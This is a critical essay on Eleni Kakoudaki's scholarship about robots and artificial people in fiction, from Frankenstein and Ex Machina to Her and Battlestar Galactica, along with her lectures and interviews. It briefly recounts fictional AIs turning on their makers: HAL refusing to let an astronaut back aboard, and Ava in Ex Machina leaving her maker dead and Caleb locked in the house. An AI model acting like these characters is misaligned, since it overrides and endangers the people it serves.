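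Willmetts found the comparison with Black labour interesting but had never seen it in Asimov's other robot stories, because none of the robots in them complains about its rights. This is weak evidence, since a robot that must obey cannot easily complain. Gregory Hampton (2016), who reviewed the book for *Technology and Culture*, had published his own study of slaves and robots in fiction a year earlier, so Kakoudaki was not the only scholar working on the subject.

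A more serious difficulty is that enslaved people were always human, while Andrew has to become human. Reading his story as an allegory of slavery therefore risks suggesting that people must earn freedom through talent and good behaviour. The handcuffed man in *Volcano* is in much the same position, since he has to make himself useful before the police listen. Kakoudaki can reply that she treats personhood as a legal and political status, which states have withheld from human beings. That reply works for the court cases but less well for the ending, where Andrew satisfies the old definition of a human being instead of changing it, and every other robot remains property.

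### The existential cyborg

The fourth element is the existential cyborg, an artificial person used to ask what makes anyone real. Typically, a character discovers that she is artificial. Rachael in *Blade Runner* learns that her memories belong to someone else, and an officer in the television series *Battlestar Galactica* learns that she is a Cylon, one of the enemy's manufactured people. Kakoudaki reduces such plots to a formula, "I thought I was A but now I know I am B", and notices that the character is always more self-aware as B, when she knows she is artificial, than she was as A, when she thought she was human.

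She connects this to Descartes, who took his own thinking as proof that he existed. It also comes partly from the Cold War, when American fiction was full of hidden enemies and Philip K. Dick wrote about people who couldn't be sure what they were. By the end of the newer *Battlestar Galactica*, the distinction between humans and Cylons has stopped mattering much. They have children together, and as Kakoudaki told American University, the survivors might as well ask each other, "Do you know how to cook?"

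She doesn't think it is always good to blur the boundary between real and artificial people. In Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001), a couple whose son is in a coma take in a robot boy, then abandon him in a forest after the son recovers. The robot is the obvious victim, but Kakoudaki points out that the parents had been ready to accept either child, so the real boy was replaceable too.

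Kakoudaki describes only parts of the astronaut's body as replaced in Frederik Pohl's novel *Man Plus*, and Willmetts objected that the surgery goes much further. He is right, because the surgeons leave very little of the man unaltered, but her argument doesn't depend on how much of his body is replaced.

### The quarrel with Haraway and Hayles

Kakoudaki's account conflicts with those of the two best-known theorists in the field. In "A Cyborg Manifesto" (1985), Donna Haraway, a historian of science, used the mixture of human and machine as an image for a politics without fixed borders between natural and artificial, or between men and women. N. Katherine Hayles, a literary critic, argued in *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) that since the 1940s scientists and writers had come to think of people as patterns of information, which could in principle combine with intelligent machines.

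Both treat the artificial figure as a sign that something has recently changed, whereas Kakoudaki sees a very old figure that keeps bringing readers back to the question of who counts as human. Her disagreement with Haraway is sharpest over origins. Haraway wrote that her cyborg has no origin story in the Western sense and isn't made of mud. The artificial people in Kakoudaki's book descend from such stories, and two of the most important, Pandora and the golem, are made of earth. The book's artificial people also tend to have emphatically male or female bodies, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that cyborgs will loosen the hold of gender.

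Haraway could answer that she never meant to describe the cyborgs in films. She called her manifesto an ironic political myth. She knew that the cyborg came out of military research and hoped it would prove disloyal to its origins. Many examples of stereotyped robots wouldn't refute that hope, though they might make it seem less likely to come true.

Hayles has an answer to the puzzle of repetition. She borrowed the word "skeuomorph" for a feature that has lost its function but refers back to a time when it had one. Her example was the vinyl dashboard in her Toyota, which was moulded to look stitched. Old plots might survive in robot stories in the same way, as a familiar covering for something new. She could add that her history concerns what scientists believed about information and bodies, and that she herself criticised the idea that a mind could do without a body.

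More recent critics have also taken positions between the two sides. Chang (2024), in *Perceiving the Human through the Nonhuman*, reads "The Bicentennial Man" as a posthumanist story that undermines the border between humans and robots. Kakoudaki's emphasis on rights draws attention to how well that border holds, since the robot Andrew must die to cross it. DeFalco, in *Reading Robots*, argues that fictional and actual robots form a loop, because designers of care robots often copy the looks and story patterns of fiction.

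That loop is a problem for Kakoudaki's third premise if she means that imaginary robots have nothing to do with real ones. But she had said in Maryland that imaginary robots often inspire research, so she presumably means only that a robot story can affect people whether or not the machine exists. On that reading, she has the stronger argument about stories, though Haraway and Hayles still give the better explanation of what changes when people live with the machines.

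## Essays, lectures and interviews on robots and AI since the book

Kakoudaki spent much of the summer of 2014 explaining *Anatomy of a Robot* to people outside her field. In July, American University reported that she avoids predicting humanity's future. On 31 July she spent half an hour on The Kojo Nnamdi Show, a talk programme on the Washington public radio station WAMU. When the guest host, Todd Kliman, asked where robot stories were heading, she was more willing to make predictions.

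### Forecasts about robot stories

Kakoudaki thought the robot uprising was losing its appeal as a plot. She believed it had been powerful in the twentieth century because it recalled slavery and racial conflict, and that the Cold War kept it appealing for longer by supplying another version of us against them. In newer stories she saw people and robots fighting together against other people and robots, as some humans and Cylons do in *Battlestar Galactica*. In *Elysium* (2013), where the rich live on a space station above a ruined earth, the real conflict is between people, and the robots help whoever can give them orders.

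Robot revolts continued in film and television. In *Ex Machina*, which came out a few months later, and the series *Westworld*, which began in 2016, robots turn on the people who made them. But both make it easy to side with the robots, which supports her view that the line no longer runs neatly between people and machines.

Kliman also asked about slavery in ancient Greece. Kakoudaki answered that people in the ancient world usually became slaves through war or debt and could become free again, whereas the slavery of the seventeenth to nineteenth centuries was hereditary and racist. She saw a problem in comparing either kind with robots, because nobody has ever created a human being as a programmable slave. She suspected that the ideal robot servant reflects an owner's wish for a slave whom no one could free.

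She next predicted that clones would stop working as outsiders in science fiction. In films such as *The Island* (2005), adult clones wait in storage until somebody needs their organs, but a real clone would start as a cell, be born and grow up. Kakoudaki thought audiences would struggle to see anything that grows as artificial, because stories have shown artificial people starting life as adults for centuries. She gave the same reason for the shortage of artificial children in fiction.

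Some writers had already made the change. The clones in the television series *Orphan Black*, which began in 2013, grew up in ordinary families. But in *Mickey 17* (2025) a machine prints a new adult copy of a man each time he dies, so a filmmaker who wants an adult copy can invent a different technology.

Kakoudaki predicted a change in what people regard as distinctively human. Enlightenment philosophers chose reason, because being alive did not distinguish humans from animals. Twentieth-century robots could reason but had few other human qualities, so writers located humanity in feeling, intuition and the unconscious. Kakoudaki expected that as cars and houses became smart, reason and responsiveness would no longer separate people from machines, and living in an organic body would matter again.

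Kakoudaki sees robots as experiments that simplify the hard question of what makes people human, rather than as imitations competing with people. She told Kliman that it is easy to tell a robot it isn't human because it has no sense of humour, but hard to tell a person that a sense of humour is what makes them human.

The first half of this forecast has since come true, because language models have made reasoning something that no longer distinguishes people from machines. The second half is less certain. Several psychological studies suggest that people respond to intelligent machines by treating emotion as more important to being human, but it isn't clear that they would also consider a body essential.

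### HAL, Samantha and a chapter for computer scientists

Kliman played clips of two famous characters without bodies. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), refuses to let an astronaut back on board. Samantha, the operating system in *Her* (2013), organises a lonely man's life, and he falls in love with her.

Kakoudaki found the technology realistic enough, since a computer could plausibly help to run a spacecraft or sort somebody's email. Their voices turn the two programs into characters. Any voice has pitch and tone, so listeners hear a gender and an emotion in it, and she thought this was why even "disembodied" characters kept strong echoes of bodily experience. Scarlett Johansson sounds faintly amused throughout *Her*. With an impersonal computer voice, the film would have lost what the audience hears beyond the words. The director, Spike Jonze, must have cared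 about this too, because he replaced another actress's voice with Johansson's after filming.

Samantha only partly fits the forecast about bodies. She worries about not having one and finds a woman to stand in for her physically, which fits Kakoudaki's view. But the man falls in love with her even though she has no body, and audiences had little trouble believing it.

A few days after the interview, she published "Affect and Machines in the Media" (Kakoudaki, 2014), a chapter for people who build such systems, in *The Oxford Handbook of Affective Computing*. Affective computing is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines recognise or express emotion. For example, a tutoring program might notice when a student is frustrated. The chapter surveyed robots, androids, cyborgs and computers in fiction, covering the relation between reality and fiction, intelligent machines in science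 fiction, fantasies about interfaces, and patterns of emotion. As in her Maryland talk, she argued that fiction shapes what people expect of real machines, this time through a "cultural archive" that affects people without their noticing.

This is a useful warning for engineers, who often rely on stereotypes when they decide how a machine should show feeling. For example, they may raise a robot's eyebrows to show surprise, although experiments have found that surprised people rarely do this. Researchers on emotion and machines have cited Kakoudaki for the more general point that fictional robots are usually clever but cold, and that characters like Data in *Star Trek* seem to need emotion to be human. They used it only to introduce their subject, which is roughly the purpose she wrote the chapter for.

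### *Frankenstein* as making and unmaking

"Unmaking People", her essay in a special *Frankenstein* issue of *Science Fiction Studies* in July 2018, grew from an idea she had already explained to Kliman. Victor Frankenstein brings his creature to life and then runs away from him. She regards his running away, which most readers leave out, as the second half of the same scene. She pointed out that everybody knows what it is like to be rejected, while few people will ever bring a body to life with lightning.

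Kakoudaki started with the 1818 and 1831 versions of Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*. The familiar story of a scientist who plays God and suffers for it owes a great deal to the revision. By then Shelley had seen the first stage version, *Presumption*. In her new introduction she called Victor a student of "unhallowed arts", wrote that any attempt to mock the Creator's work must be frightful, and used the word "hideous" five times. She also gave Victor new speeches of guilt. Kakoudaki thinks these changes make his disgust look like a religious duty and lead readers to ask whether he should have started the experiment, rather than how he behaved once it had worked.

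Kakoudaki overstated the contrast between the 1818 and 1831 editions of *Frankenstein* when she wrote that the theme of overreaching is missing from the 1818 text. In that text, Victor already warns against trying "to become greater than his nature will allow" and compares himself to an archangel who wanted to be all-powerful. But Shelley did add much of the piety in 1831, and Kakoudaki's argument depends mostly on those additions.

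Without the piety, Victor's reaction is hard to explain. Kakoudaki compared *Frankenstein* with *Caleb Williams* (1794), by Shelley's father William Godwin, in which a powerful man hunts a servant across England to protect his reputation. Readers can see what that man gains, but Victor gains nothing by rejecting the creature. Although he has discovered how life begins, he never properly explains why he rejects the creature.

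Kakoudaki found the same pattern of making and unmaking throughout *Frankenstein*. Victor collapses after each death in his family until the thought of revenge revives him. The explorer Walton, who hears his story, swings between enthusiasm and depression. The creature seems the most fully alive, and says that life is dear to him even if it is only "an accumulation of anguish".

Statues and corpses come to life only in fiction, but the reverse, de-animation, happens in reality. Kakoudaki's examples include slavery, colonial rule and the loss of legal rights. She thinks people draw on this history, often without realising it, when they tell stories about objects coming to life. She chose *The Stepford Wives* (1975), in which the husbands of a suburb replace their wives with mechanical copies, as a story that shows de-animation directly.

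She took the idea of unmaking partly from two philosophers. Ian Hacking wrote about "making up people", meaning that doctors and social scientists create new kinds of person by classifying people. Victor makes the creature twice, first by building him and then by classing him as a monster, which shuts him out of human society. Judith Butler wrote about "undoing" the human, or loosening the categories people use to decide whom to recognise as a person. On Butler's view, letting the creature in wouldn't be enough, because a category with a border always leaves somebody outside.

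Kakoudaki writes that she echoes both of them only loosely. Hacking's ideas may suit the novel even better than she suggests, because he was also interested in how people change in response to a label. The creature tells Victor that he was good until misery made him a fiend.

### Does the creature suffer for being artificial?

Kakoudaki's central claim is that Frankenstein's creature suffers because people reject him, not because he is artificial. His own speeches mostly support her. When he confronts Victor, he complains of loneliness and exclusion, and promises to be good again if Victor makes him happy. The novel's best evidence comes from a cottage where he hides for months. The blind old man who lives there is kind to him when they talk, but when the family comes home the son beats the creature, though none of them knows that anybody built him.

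The scene also shows that Kakoudaki neglects the creature's appearance. She gives it little more than a footnote citing an article by the critic Denise Gigante, and she calls the violence against him unexplainable. That may be true of Victor, but the family's reason is plain. They see a man about eight feet tall, with watery eyes and yellowish skin stretched tight over his muscles, kneeling in front of their father.

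The creature's looks also come from the way Victor built him. Victor made him so big because small parts would have slowed the work down. The creature knows that Victor's work made him ugly. He asks why Victor formed a monster so hideous that even his maker turned away, and he later demands a companion with the same defects. These passages are hard to reconcile with Kakoudaki's statement that he never worries that his construction makes him ineligible for human company.

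A narrower version of her claim holds. Neither being built nor being ugly makes the creature unfit for company, so the people who drive him away wrong him whatever their reason. Racism also often involves rejecting people for how their skin looks, so her argument about race would be stronger if she paid more attention to his appearance.

### The two androids of *Ex Machina*

In the second half of the essay, Kakoudaki discussed Alex Garland's film. Nathan, the owner of a technology company, invites a young programmer, Caleb, to his remote house to test an android named Ava. Nathan calls it a Turing test, after the mathematician Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 that a judge should exchange typed messages with a person and a machine and try to tell them apart. Caleb already knows that Ava is a machine. She has a human face and hands, but he can see the machinery inside her body.

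Kakoudaki was more interested in Kyoko, who cooks and cleans for Nathan, sleeps with him and never speaks. Nathan says she doesn't understand English. Caleb and the audience assume she is human until she peels back her skin and shows the metal underneath. In Kakoudaki's view, Kyoko has by then passed any test that matters in daily life. Nathan could have given Ava skin and clothes too, but he leaves her machinery showing because there would be nothing to test without it. Caleb also becomes so unsure of himself that he cuts his own arm to check that he is human.

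Nathan is as cruel to Kyoko while she seems human as he is after the film reveals that she is a robot. Kakoudaki concluded that people can become so absorbed in how they might treat artificial people that they overlook how they treat real ones. She also thought some critics who accused the film of turning women into objects had confused being a manufactured object with being treated as one. Ava and Kyoko are objects because Nathan built them, but he and Caleb ignore Kyoko early on because she appears to be an Asian servant, and people ignore human women for the same reason.

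Kakoudaki also criticized the ending. After Nathan's death, Ava covers herself with skin from the discarded androids in his closet, most of it from an Asian woman's body. She leaves Caleb locked in the house and goes out into the world as a white woman in a cocktail dress, without helping any of the other androids. Kakoudaki described her as making a female identity "out of the detritus of what patriarchy has done to women".

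This is a sharp reading of the film, but Kyoko passes for human mainly because nobody asks her anything. Kakoudaki concedes that Kyoko might fail Turing's own test, since she has no language. Kyoko's case shows that people normally accept each other as human without proof, but it doesn't settle whether she can suffer. If she couldn't, hurting her would be a different act from hurting a woman. Kakoudaki calls the urge to sort real people from artificial ones a fetish. She has good reason to distrust whoever does the sorting, because people have often used claims about nature to deny others their rights. But anyone who wants to know whether a machine can be harmed still has to ask what kind of thing it is.

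### Lawyers, doctors and radio listeners

Kakoudaki lists several invitations from outside literature and film in the years after the book. In May 2015 she lectured on robots and rights at the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington's law school. She gave versions of "Unmaking People" at a *Frankenstein* conference in Wisconsin in 2017 and in a history of science series in Nova Scotia in 2018, and both took the story up to *Westworld*. In October 2018 she gave a plenary talk on bioethics and the Frankenstein tradition at the annual meeting of the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities. Two days after her genetics lecture in Los Angeles in November 2019, she spoke at the Cedars-Sinai medical centre on how genetic technology might change the meaning of "caring" in medicine. Her reading of *Frankenstein* suits such audiences well, because in it Victor's experiment succeeds but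 he fails to care for his creation.

In August 2014 a reader of the science fiction website io9 asked her how far back robots go, and the site printed her reply in *A Brief History Of The First Robots To Appear In Fiction*. She dated robots "as we know them" to *R.U.R.* and the 1920s, when people quickly began using them to criticise factories, capitalism and modern life. The play's robots also fight in armies, so she connected them with the trauma of the First World War. In a 1929 comic piece by Stephen Leacock, robots play golf and deliver marriage proposals for their owners. Once people had the robot, she said, they could recognise older figures such as the golem as its precursors. This partly answers the complaint that her book stretches the word "robot", because she grants that people saw the resemblance only in hindsight.

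On radio she often talked about bodies. She told Kliman that robots appeal to people who would like more control over themselves, while zombies are all appetite and have no choices to make. In *Sexy Robots*, a 2015 episode of the podcast Imaginary Worlds, she said that viewers enjoy imagining themselves without a messy human body, as well as without emotion. In a segment of the public radio programme Studio 360, also called *Sexy Robots*, she discussed the fantasy of a robot lover who never ages and has replaceable parts. Some social scientists have proposed building robot prostitutes or soldiers to take the abuse that people now suffer. Kakoudaki thought this missed the point, because "we treat objects really well" while people routinely treat each other badly.

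She also took part in an hour-long episode on AI for the podcast *Science for the People* in December 2015, and the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation interviewed her about *Frankenstein* and *Westworld* in March 2018. She reached her largest known audience through Quartz's July 2017 short film *Why we love movies and TV shows about robots*, which had 685,000 views within about five weeks. In it, she explained why the robots are so often the best-loved characters. She does not appear to have published or said anything in public between 2021 and 2026 about chatbots, language models, AI safety or the moral status of machines.
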